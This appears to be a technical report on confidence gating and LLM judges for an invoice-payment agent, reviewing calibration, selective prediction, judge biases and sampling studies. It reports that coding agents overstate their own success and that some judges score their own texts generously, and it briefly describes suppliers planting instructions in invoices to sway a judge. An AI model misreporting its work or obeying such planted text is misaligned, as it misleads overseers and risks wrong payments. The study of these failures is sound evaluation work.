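| Token probabilities | Code averages the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote | Access to those probabilities |
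| Agreement | The model answers the same question several times, and code measures how often the answers match in meaning | Several runs per case |
| Trained probe | A small classifier estimates correctness from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text | The model's weights and graded examples |
| Second model | Another model reads the input and the answer and estimates whether the answer is correct | An extra call, and graded examples if the company trains the model |

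A company that rents its model from a commercial provider may have few ways to measure the model's confidence. Providers often withhold token probabilities (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *ConfidenceBench*, 2026), and a probe needs access to the model's internal activations. Checking whether repeated runs give the same answer works with any model, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. This method also misses errors that the model repeats on every run, as it might with a badly scanned invoice.

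### Calibration and resolution

A gate needs a score with both calibration and resolution. A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed accuracy, so that 90 percent of outputs scored 0.90 are correct. Its *resolution* is how well it separates outputs that are likely to be correct from those that are not.

Suppose a difficult batch has 100 drafts, of which 90 are correct. A program that scores every draft 0.90 is perfectly calibrated but useless for gating. With a threshold of 0.95, clerks review all 100 drafts for $300. With a threshold below 0.90, the company pays all 100 without review, and the 10 mistakes cost $600. A better program scores 80 of the drafts 0.975, of which 78 are correct, and the other 20 drafts 0.60, of which 12 are correct. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it lets the company pay the 80 without review and send only the 20 to clerks. The two mistakes and 20 reviews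 cost $180 in total.

The *Brier score* measures both properties together. It is the average squared difference between the score p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If code groups the outputs by their score, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = average of (p − y)² = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's score and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it is the same for every score applied to the same outputs.

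In the batch of 100 drafts, uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and both programs have a calibration error of zero. The constant score has zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.09. The better score has a resolution of 0.8 × (0.975 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.9)², or 0.0225, so its Brier score is 0.09 − 0.0225, or 0.0675.

A company can repair poor calibration by collecting outputs with known results and fitting a curve that converts each raw score into the accuracy observed at that score. But the usual curves never reverse the order of two scores, so they cannot move a bad draft below a good one that it outscored. Researchers measure ranking with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*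 (2026), recalibration cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 16–27 points to about 3 or less. The AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the study's main confidence measure, and recalibration could not close that difference.

### How much work a score can automate

Raising the threshold usually reduces errors among the accepted outputs, but it also reduces coverage, the share of cases the system handles without escalation. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured this trade-off for most of the sources in the table. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. Almost all their questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer appears in a supplied passage. They trained a probe with only 2,305 parameters on graded answers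 and tested it on 10,705 other answers, 81 percent of which were correct.

They also trained classifiers that read only the text of the question, passage and answer, an approach a company could use with a closed model. For each score, they found the thresholds that would bring the accepted answers to 90, 95 or 97 percent accuracy and recorded the coverage at each.

| Score | AUROC | Calibration error | Resolution | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 97% |
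|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| LLM judge | 0.72 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error in the table, but it could not be used to automate any answers. It took only 8 distinct values across more than 10,000 answers, and the LLM judge's score took only 13, so a threshold on either score accepts or rejects large groups of answers at once. Even the group with the highest stated confidence contained too many mistakes to accept automatically. The probe had a much larger calibration error because its scores were too low. Recalibration reduced that error from 0.07 to 0.0001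 without changing how the probe ranked the answers.

The probe also made better use of reviewers' time. With its threshold set for 95 percent accuracy, 43 percent of the answers it sent for review were wrong, compared with 19 percent of all answers. Token probabilities worked well only when averaged over the answer alone. Including the rest of the output, much of which was punctuation and labels required by the format, lowered their AUROC from 0.80 to 0.64. An invoice agent that uses them should average over the amount and account number and ignore the surrounding JSON.

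Alves and Vermeersch then tested the scores on six datasets not used in training. The model answered only 65 percent of these questions correctly. The probe still ranked answers fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.82, but its coverage at 95 percent accuracy fell from 62.1 to 20.7 percent. No other score in the table covered more than 0.4 percent. Even the probe's 20.7 percent is optimistic, because the researchers chose the new threshold using the same answers on which they measured coverage. When they kept the threshold fixed at 0.5, the accuracy of the answers the probe accepted fell from 95 to 88 percent, so a company in the same position would have more than twice the error rate without having changed its settings.

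The study is good evidence that calibration alone is a poor way to choose a confidence score, but weaker evidence about how the methods would rank in a modern product. The same 2-billion-parameter model supplied the answers, the stated confidence and the LLM judge's grades, and a larger model might assess itself much better. All the tasks were question answering. Egen AI, a consultancy that sells AI services, employs both researchers and funded the work.

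The study left out agreement between repeated answers because of its cost. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and a probe in five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. On the 842 questions with all three signals, agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032). Its calibration was worse, but it had the best Brier score. The probe came between the two.

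Stated confidence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, asked for one of five phrases such as "fairly confident", or let the models pass on a question, with a penalty for wrong answers. The three measures barely correlated with one another. Of 15,000 numerical scores, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8 percent of these same questions when they had the option.

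### Stated confidence in stronger models

Some larger models are much better at this. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked each for an answer and a probability. The questions covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, exact words from books, and facts nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25 percent would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, including the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

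The tie with the volunteer is misleading because a Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7 percent of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.827 would have scored 0.143. Its stated confidence improved on that by 0.040. The volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right 70.5 percent of the time. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.705 would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's stated confidence improved on that by 0.103. By this measure, the volunteer was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

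Newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol routinely stated 90 to 100 percent confidence when answering questions as agents, but were right far less often than that. The share of confident mistakes varied with the grading method, but a substantial number remained under every method tested.

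*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that confidence scores are usually more informative when a model gives them after answering rather than before. On mathematics problems, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence scores rose from 0.50 before answering to 0.79 after.

The ChatGPT Health study came closer to testing a product in public use. It asked the tool for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each recommendation. According to the peer review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, confidence averaged 79.3 percent when the recommended urgency was right and 76.1 percent when it was wrong. Scores within each group typically varied by about 8 points, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, the AUROC would be only about 0.61.

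Even that small difference might have arisen because the tool was more confident on easy cases. The study presented each written case, or vignette, in 16 versions, so the researchers could compare responses to the same case. Within a vignette, each additional 10 points of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct recommendation by 0.78, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.39 to 1.54 (p = 0.468), so the data showed no clear relation. The researchers concluded that the tool's confidence was not an informative signal of accuracy, but the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate relation in either direction. A gate could also use confidence scores to identify hard cases. The comparison within vignettes deliberately excludes differences in difficulty between cases, but a gap of 3 points offers little help in identifying the hard ones either.

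### Bounding the error rate

Suppose the invoice company has a score with good resolution and wants no more than 2 percent of its unreviewed payments to be wrong. It could pick a threshold that met this target on past drafts, but the past result might have been lucky. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a way to allow for this:

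1. Grade a set of past outputs that played no part in building the score.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the outputs that the gate would have accepted and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound, a cautious estimate of how high the true error rate might be.
4. Choose the threshold with the most coverage among those whose bound is within the target. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

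Suppose the gate would have accepted 500 past drafts with 5 errors. The observed error rate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound is about 2.1 percent, so the threshold fails. With 10 errors in 1,000 drafts, the bound is about 1.7 percent and the threshold passes. Testing many thresholds raises the chance that at least one passes by luck, so the method requires a higher confidence level for each. With ten candidates, each must pass at 99.5 percent confidence. This raises the bound for 10 errors in 1,000 drafts to about 2.1 percent, so the company needs more graded drafts.

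The method belongs to *selective prediction*, the study of systems that may decline to answer, and is closely related to *conformal prediction*, which also uses held-out examples to turn an unproven score into a statistical guarantee. Standard conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A payment system needs a single amount, so Dong and Shinnou control the error rate among accepted answers instead. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends the conformal approach to errors of different sizes, which would let a company count a duplicate $1,240 payment as worse than a wrong delivery charge.

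All these guarantees assume *exchangeability*, which in practice means that the graded examples and future cases come from the same mix and the system stays the same. A model update or a change in traffic can break this assumption. If the agent's near-duplicates rose from 120 to 1,000 a day and its accuracy on them stayed at 60 percent, the overall error rate would rise from 1 to about 4.2 percent. The company would then miss its 2 percent target with the same threshold.

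*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a shift in the mix of cases towards harder ones. A single threshold exceeded its error limit in 31 to 39 percent of trials, while separate thresholds for each group of cases stayed at or near the limit. However, in another of the study's tests, setting thresholds by both subject and difficulty cut coverage from 85 to 48 percent.

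In the invoice agent, a rule that sends every near-duplicate to a clerk would serve the same purpose. The gate passes these drafts because they score above 0.95. Even at $60 each, the mistakes in them cost $2,880 a day, while reviewing all 120 drafts would cost $360. To set a separate threshold, the company has to know which group to examine and have enough graded examples from it.

### Agents that take many steps

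An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a gate needs the probability that the whole task will succeed. Multiplying the confidence scores of the steps can give the wrong probability even when each score is perfectly calibrated, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows with a coin example. Suppose one coin flip decides two steps, so that a score of 0.5 is calibrated for each and the product is 0.25. The task actually succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. An invoice agent has the first kind of dependence when one blurred scan causes it to misread both the supplier and the amount.

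Calibration can also change during a task. Lin and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B estimate its chance of eventual success after every step of a question-answering task. Its estimates were 17 points too low on average at the first step and 32 points too high by the sixth. Recalibrating all the steps together made the overall calibration look almost perfect but left the late overconfidence essentially unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly, but its average calibration gap was about twice as large as the Qwen agent's.

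A research agent's stated confidence is most useful at the end of a run. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked five open models as they searched the web to answer hard questions. Confidence stated at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, better than token probabilities and, in most comparisons, better than agreement across eight runs. Halfway through, no signal exceeded an AUROC of 0.60. The researchers attribute this largely to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, 87 percent of runs included at least one abandoned line of search, so confidence in the early line had little to do with the result. They found that restarting a finished run with low final confidence worked better than interrupting a run midway.

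Coding agents gave much worse results. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* and asked each model to estimate the chance that its own finished work was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
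| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance. *Beyond Calibration* found the reverse pattern. During the work, confidence usually fell, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A system that asked a person whenever an agent became less confident would have interrupted successful and failed runs about equally.

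Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast with Li and colleagues' result. A research agent can often check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, whereas a plausible program can fail a test that the agent has never seen. An agent paying an invoice faces both situations. It can compare the amount with the purchase order, but an altered duplicate looks plausible unless it searches past payments. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also found that tools that return noisy evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident.

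Kaddour and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by telling the reviewing model to look for bugs before it gave an estimate. This lowered Claude's average calibration gap from 37 to 24 points. Its ranking also seemed to improve, though the sample was too small to be sure. The bug search raised the cost of each assessment from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered all the scores without improving the ranking, and ordinary recalibration corrected the scores far better.

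Training can improve an agent's confidence scores more substantially. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for giving confidence at each step that matched the task's eventual outcome. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of that gain came from simpler clues, since step number and output length predicted success at least as well in two of the three environments. In live runs, the average calibration gap fell from 42 points to less than 12. The agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and remained much weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A gate could use such a score to send difficult invoices to a clerk, but the score would be less useful for catching occasional mistakes on routine ones.

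## How an LLM judge grades, and where it errs

The deterministic checks and the confidence gate let through 48 duplicate payments a day. An LLM judge can find them afterwards by reading two differently worded invoices and working out whether they cover the same delivery. But the judge makes mistakes too, so the company has to test it before relying on its grades.

### Building a judge for one criterion

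A judge takes an output, a set of instructions and usually some supporting documents, and returns a verdict. The verdict can be a score, a label, a ranking, a choice between outputs or a written explanation (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*).

The company starts with the criterion. "Is this payment correct?" is too broad, because it leaves the judge to decide which kinds of mistake matter. A criterion for duplicates could read: "Fail the payment if an earlier paid invoice covers the same delivery. Pass it if the goods are the same but the delivery is new." The second sentence is there to keep the judge from failing payments for regular monthly orders, which look much like duplicates.

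The company then chooses what the judge receives. Suppose it receives only the payment and the agent's explanation, "This is the regular monthly paper order, and the company has not paid for it before." That explanation is true for a real monthly order but false for invoice 20417-B, the renumbered duplicate. However capable the judge is, it can't tell the two cases apart without the source documents, which here are the supplier's earlier paid invoices and the delivery records. Ordinary code can retrieve them.

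The company could also give the judge the record of the agent's steps, which shows whether the agent searched past payments. That helps the judge grade how the agent works, but it does not settle whether this payment is a duplicate. The company would do better to leave out the agent's explanation, which adds no evidence and might persuade the judge. A reference answer, such as an experienced clerk's decision on the same invoice, makes grading easier, but live payments do not have one.

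The verdict could be a pass or fail, or a score from 1 to 10. People find scales hard to use consistently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined six sets of outputs that several people had rated on a scale. An individual rater's score matched the rounded average of the others' scores only 51 to 73 percent of the time. A scale also leaves the company to decide whether a 6 is good enough. It does record how serious a mistake is, but for a duplicate payment the amount already shows that.

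The invoice judge therefore answers "pass", "fail" or, when records are missing, "cannot tell". Before answering "fail", it must give the number of the earlier invoice so that code can confirm the invoice exists.

The grading described so far is *single grading*, in which the judge assesses one output at a time. In *paired grading*, the judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, which suits a company choosing between two versions of its agent. Much of the published research on judges' biases uses paired grading, so its findings apply less directly to a pass-or-fail verdict on one payment.

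### Checking the judge against people

To test the judge, the company needs a *labelled set*, a collection of cases that people have already graded. A random sample of 500 payments would contain only two or three duplicates, too few to measure sensitivity, so staff take 48 duplicates that an audit found and add 452 randomly chosen payments that were not duplicates. They try two versions of the judge, one that is given the earlier invoices and one that is not.

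| | Without earlier invoices | With earlier invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates flagged, out of 48 | 6 | 42 |
| Other payments flagged, out of 452 | 2 | 9 |
| Sensitivity | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Raw agreement with staff | 91.2% | 97.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The judge that isn't shown the earlier invoices catches six duplicates only because those duplicates contain words such as "second reminder". It still agrees with staff 91.2 percent of the time because it passes nearly everything.

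*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Staff passed 90.4 percent of the payments, and the judge without the earlier invoices passed 98.4 percent. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 89.0 percent of payments (0.904 × 0.984) and both would fail about 0.2 percent (0.096 × 0.016), so they would agree on about 89.1 percent by chance. They agreed on 91.2 percent, which gives a kappa of (0.912 − 0.891) / (1 − 0.891), or 0.19.

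Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the better judge graded a full day's 10,000 payments with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 42 of the 48 duplicates and about 198 other payments, and its kappa would fall from 0.83 to about 0.29. The company should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each criterion. It also has to correct the raw share of flagged payments, which would overstate the share of duplicates fivefold.

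*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of check on a system that drafts pest-control advice for farmers in Ghana. Agricultural officers had reviewed 135 drafts and made substantial changes to 19. The judge flagged 16 of those 19 and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 116, for a sensitivity of 84 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. The paper gives a kappa of 0.77, but these counts produce 0.84. With only 19 bad drafts, the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 60 to 97 percent. Drafts with mistakes that the officers overlooked also counted as good.

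A published benchmark cannot replace a company's own labelled set. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chat answers, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. It agreed with the JudgeBench labels 66 percent of the time, with a kappa of only 0.28.

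### When experts disagree and criteria change

Suppose the company has paid $900 for toner, and the supplier sends a replacement invoice for $940 because it forgot the delivery charge. The agent pays the full $940. One accountant labels this a duplicate, while another calls it a new invoice with the wrong amount. If one of them decided which label to use, the judge would still have to apply an ambiguous criterion to the next replacement invoice.

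At least two people should therefore label the same cases independently, and the kappa between them gives a realistic standard for the judge. They can then discuss each disagreement. Sometimes one person has missed a document and can correct the label, but in other cases, as with the toner, the criterion needs rewriting, perhaps to "Fail the payment if it pays again for anything an earlier payment covered." Careful experts will still disagree on some cases, and it makes little sense to penalise the judge for agreeing with one of them. Rao and Callison-Burch report results separately for cases where all raters agreed and cases where they split.

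Nobody thought of replacement invoices when writing the original criterion. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) named this problem *criteria drift*. The paper introduced EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes candidate graders as code or model prompts, and selects the graders that best match a user's grades. Users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they saw.

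This makes it risky to write all the criteria in advance and never revise them. After each change to the criteria, staff have to relabel the affected cases. They should also set aside some labelled cases for a final test, because a judge will look better than it is on the cases used to refine its instructions.

### Order, length and tone

In paired grading, the order of the two outputs can change the verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how much more often the verdict changed when the two answers were swapped than when the same prompt was repeated. The difference was 37 and 21 percentage points for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

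Order still matters a great deal in some settings. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four somewhat older models compare summaries of science news. When the summaries were similar in length and the models could not call a tie, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24 to 53 percent of the verdicts. In seven of eight settings, the judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt.

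Order effects also vary with the model and the task. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) found that three judges picked the first answer 61 to 66 percent of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second position when judging a set of summaries, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost no position preference. Norman and colleagues had tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on chat answers, where its choices were only 4 points from an even split between the positions.

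The standard remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if the verdicts match. Zarei and colleagues also let the judges answer "equal" and had them write an analysis of each summary before comparing them. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent. But the judges then called a tie in both orders on 51 to 67 percent of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9 to 29 percent. The study had no human grades, so it cannot show whether the summaries were equally good.

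Length has a less consistent effect. In Zarei and colleagues' test, the longer summary won 74 percent of decided comparisons. Its share fell to 57 percent once software held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Longer summaries may have deserved some of their original advantage, since they can include more facts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. In Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 study, all five judges marked down a better answer when it contained padding.

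*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found that several rewarded an added clause that sounded authoritative but had no content, while obvious filler counted against an answer. A company comparing two versions of its agent should therefore be suspicious if the winning version mainly sounds more expert.

Tone and invented citations still affect the verdicts of recent judge models. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote some answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and added invented citations to others. The 2026 judges were no less sensitive to either change than the 2024 ones. Their verdicts tended to shift away from the altered answer, which led to errors when it was the better one. Some of this effect may not be bias, because the rewriting may also have made answers less clear, and distrusting an invented citation can be reasonable.

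### Leniency and grading one's own work

A study from Visa's research division comes closest to the invoice company's business. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain what makes a type of merchant a low or high payment risk. Each model then graded each of the five texts ten times on a 10-point scale, using criteria such as accuracy and completeness. Twenty-six payment experts graded the same texts without knowing which model had written them.

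| Model | Score for its own text | Other four judges' average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | 8.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.08 | 9.39 | 8.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | 8.20 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | 8.05 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | 7.73 |

Gemini and Grok scored their own texts well above the other judges' average, while GPT-5.1 and Claude scored theirs about 0.3 points below it. GPT-5.1 scored its own texts almost exactly as the experts did, and Claude was still slightly more generous to its own than the experts were. This suggests that the other judges were too lenient, rather than that GPT-5.1 and Claude were too self-critical. Across all the judges and texts, the models' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than the experts'.

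In these runs, each text was labelled with its writer's name. When the researchers hid the names, the gaps between self-scores and the other judges' scores shrank by 26 percent on average, but none changed direction. The remaining gaps may come from models recognising their own style, or from some models grading all texts strictly or generously. Claude's scores support the second explanation, since it marked GPT-5.1 down about as much as itself. Each model wrote only one set of explanations, so the study is weak evidence about how the models would grade their own work elsewhere.

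LLM judges can also be stricter than people. Rao and Callison-Burch found that all three of their main LLM judges gave lower scores than people did on six of seven sets of outputs, including essays by language learners. They suggest the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria.

In pass-or-fail grading, a lenient judge has low sensitivity. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites research in which judges recognised fewer than a quarter of the bad outputs. The invoice company can detect this leniency with its labelled duplicates, but a labelled set of mostly good payments would hide it.

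### Unstable verdicts and text that sways the judge

A judge can give different verdicts on the same case. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same comparison twice, the 2026 judges repeated their verdict 91 to 98 percent of the time on questions from a wide range of topics. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs per case to measure this variation. A company can take the majority verdict of three runs, which costs three times as much as one run.

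Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Of the judges Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest preference for answers in one position. Running it again would mostly reproduce that bias.

Some text is written to influence the judge. Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of judges and security, including attacks that insert instructions into the material under assessment. In the invoice example, a supplier controls the invoice text and could address part of it to an automated reader. Lukassen and colleagues tested a much milder attempt at influence, a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer. None of the 2026 judges showed a clear bias in response, but a test with a fixed sentence is weak evidence of how they would respond to a determined attacker.

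The company can label supplier documents as evidence and tell the judge not to follow instructions in them, although the judge may not always comply. Any instructions it does follow have limited effect because it cannot overrule the deterministic checks.

### What the remedies achieve

A *panel* combines the verdicts of several judges. Suppose three judges each miss 12.5 percent of duplicates, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would miss 3 × 0.125² × 0.875 + 0.125³, or about 4.3 percent. If all three miss the same duplicates, the panel still misses 12.5 percent.

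Real judges are often closer to the second case. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with two *decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When one of these models, Jev, made its most confident mistakes, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent. The LLM judges came from three companies, and using more expensive models from the same companies did not solve the problem.

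A panel can still reduce a bias that its members do not share. In the Visa study, Gemini scored its own text 1.14 points higher than the experts did, while the other four judges scored it only 0.37 points higher on average. But for GPT-5.1's text, the other judges' average was further from the experts' score than GPT-5.1's own score was, because the panel shared a tendency to be lenient.

*Reference answers* give a judge something definite to compare an output with, but they can be wrong or too narrow, like the answer keys that caused errors in Wahi's software and CORE-Bench's grader. Feuer and colleagues also cite evidence that a reference answer can bias a score. For duplicates, the earlier paid invoice is more useful than a reference answer because it is direct evidence and is also available for live payments.

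*Trained graders* are models that developers have trained further to judge, and most decision models are trained graders. The 2026 LLM judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study cost 37 times as much as a typical decision model. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, each decision model was significantly less accurate than the LLM judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Six of the eight decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated more than 99.7 percent of their verdicts on the same mixed-topic questions.

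However, the order of the answers biased all eight, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. Converting a model into a decision model may also add a bias. A claim about what most people preferred changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 in 100 for two decision models built on it. A company should therefore test a decision model from scratch, even if it has already tested the original model.

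*Rubrics* divide a broad judgement into separate criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch cite evidence that lists of yes-or-no questions improve agreement, but separate criteria do not always make verdicts more stable. When Zarei and colleagues replaced one overall comparison with four criteria, disagreement between the two orders rose in seven of eight settings if they neither allowed ties nor asked for a written analysis. When they did both, the median disagreement was 4 percent for fluency but 43 percent for informativeness, which depends on which facts a summary includes. A company can therefore use a rubric to find which criteria still need a person to judge them.

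*Bias-bounded evaluation*, the method that Feuer and colleagues propose, offers a mathematical guarantee. The company makes changes that should not matter, such as reformatting an output, and measures how far the judge's scores move. Software then shrinks all the scores towards a central value and adds a calculated amount of random noise. If M(D) is the resulting list of scores for a batch D, and D′ is the same batch after a random change of this kind, the method guarantees that

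P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

The distance between the two lists exceeds the tolerance τ with probability at most δ. The main results used τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and for these values the proof requires the typical (root-mean-square) movement before noise to be less than 0.5 / √(2/0.01), or about 0.035 points. If reformatting typically moved the scores by 0.35 points, the software would have to shrink their spread to less than about a tenth of its original size. The proof allows any amount of noise from almost none up to a maximum, so most of the stability comes from the shrinking.

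Feuer and colleagues tested the method on four older judges, and the adjusted scores correlated 61 to 99 percent with the original rankings. The guarantee applies to one fixed batch and to biases no larger than those the company measured. It also holds only if the company measured those biases accurately, which takes enough trial changes.

It does not guarantee that the scores are right. A judge that gave every payment the same score would satisfy it. The invoice judge without the earlier invoices could also come close, because its verdicts would barely change with formatting. It would still miss 42 of the 48 duplicates.

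## Grading a sample of live traffic and estimating the true failure rate

The company cannot estimate how often the agent makes payment errors of any kind with a judge that checks only for duplicates, so it adds criteria for other mistakes, such as wrong delivery charges and wrong accounts. On this wider task, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Each night it grades 1,000 of the day's 10,000 unreviewed payments.

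The grades come too late to stop any of these payments, but they let the company estimate how often the agent fails and notice when that rate rises. The 1,000 sampled payments include about 10 of the day's 100 wrong ones, and nobody examines the other 90 or so.

### Choosing which payments to grade

In a *random sample*, every payment has the same chance of selection, so the share of wrong payments in the sample estimates the share among all payments without adjustment. But a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 12 near-duplicates and 8 payments to suppliers with new bank details, too few for the company to tell whether the agent had become worse at handling either.

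A *stratified sample* divides the payments into groups, called strata, and draws from each separately. The company could grade all 200 of the risky payments and spend the other 800 grades on routine ones. If the grades were always right, an average day would look like this:

| Kind of invoice | Payments | Graded | Wrong among those graded | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
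| Routine | 9,800 | 800 | 2.4 | 0.31% × 0.980 = 0.30% |
| Close match to a paid invoice | 120 | 120 | 48 | 40% × 0.012 = 0.48% |
| Bank details recently changed | 80 | 80 | 22 | 27.5% × 0.008 = 0.22% |
| **All** | **10,000** | **1,000** | **72.4** | **1.00%** |

In this sample, 7.2 percent of payments are wrong, which is higher than the day's rate because the sample contains a far larger share of risky payments. To correct for this, the company multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's share of all payments and adds the results. The 95 percent margin of error on the day's rate falls from about ±0.6 percentage points with a random sample to about ±0.4, and the company also learns the rate for each group.

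*Risk-weighted sampling*, which statisticians call importance sampling, gives each payment its own chance of selection, based on a score for how risky it looks. If qᵢ is the chance that a given draw selects payment i, N is the number of payments and n is the number of draws, then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ zᵢ × (1/N) / qᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 for a wrong payment and 0 for a correct one. If the software selects a payment at five times the average rate, a mistake in it counts as one fifth of a mistake.

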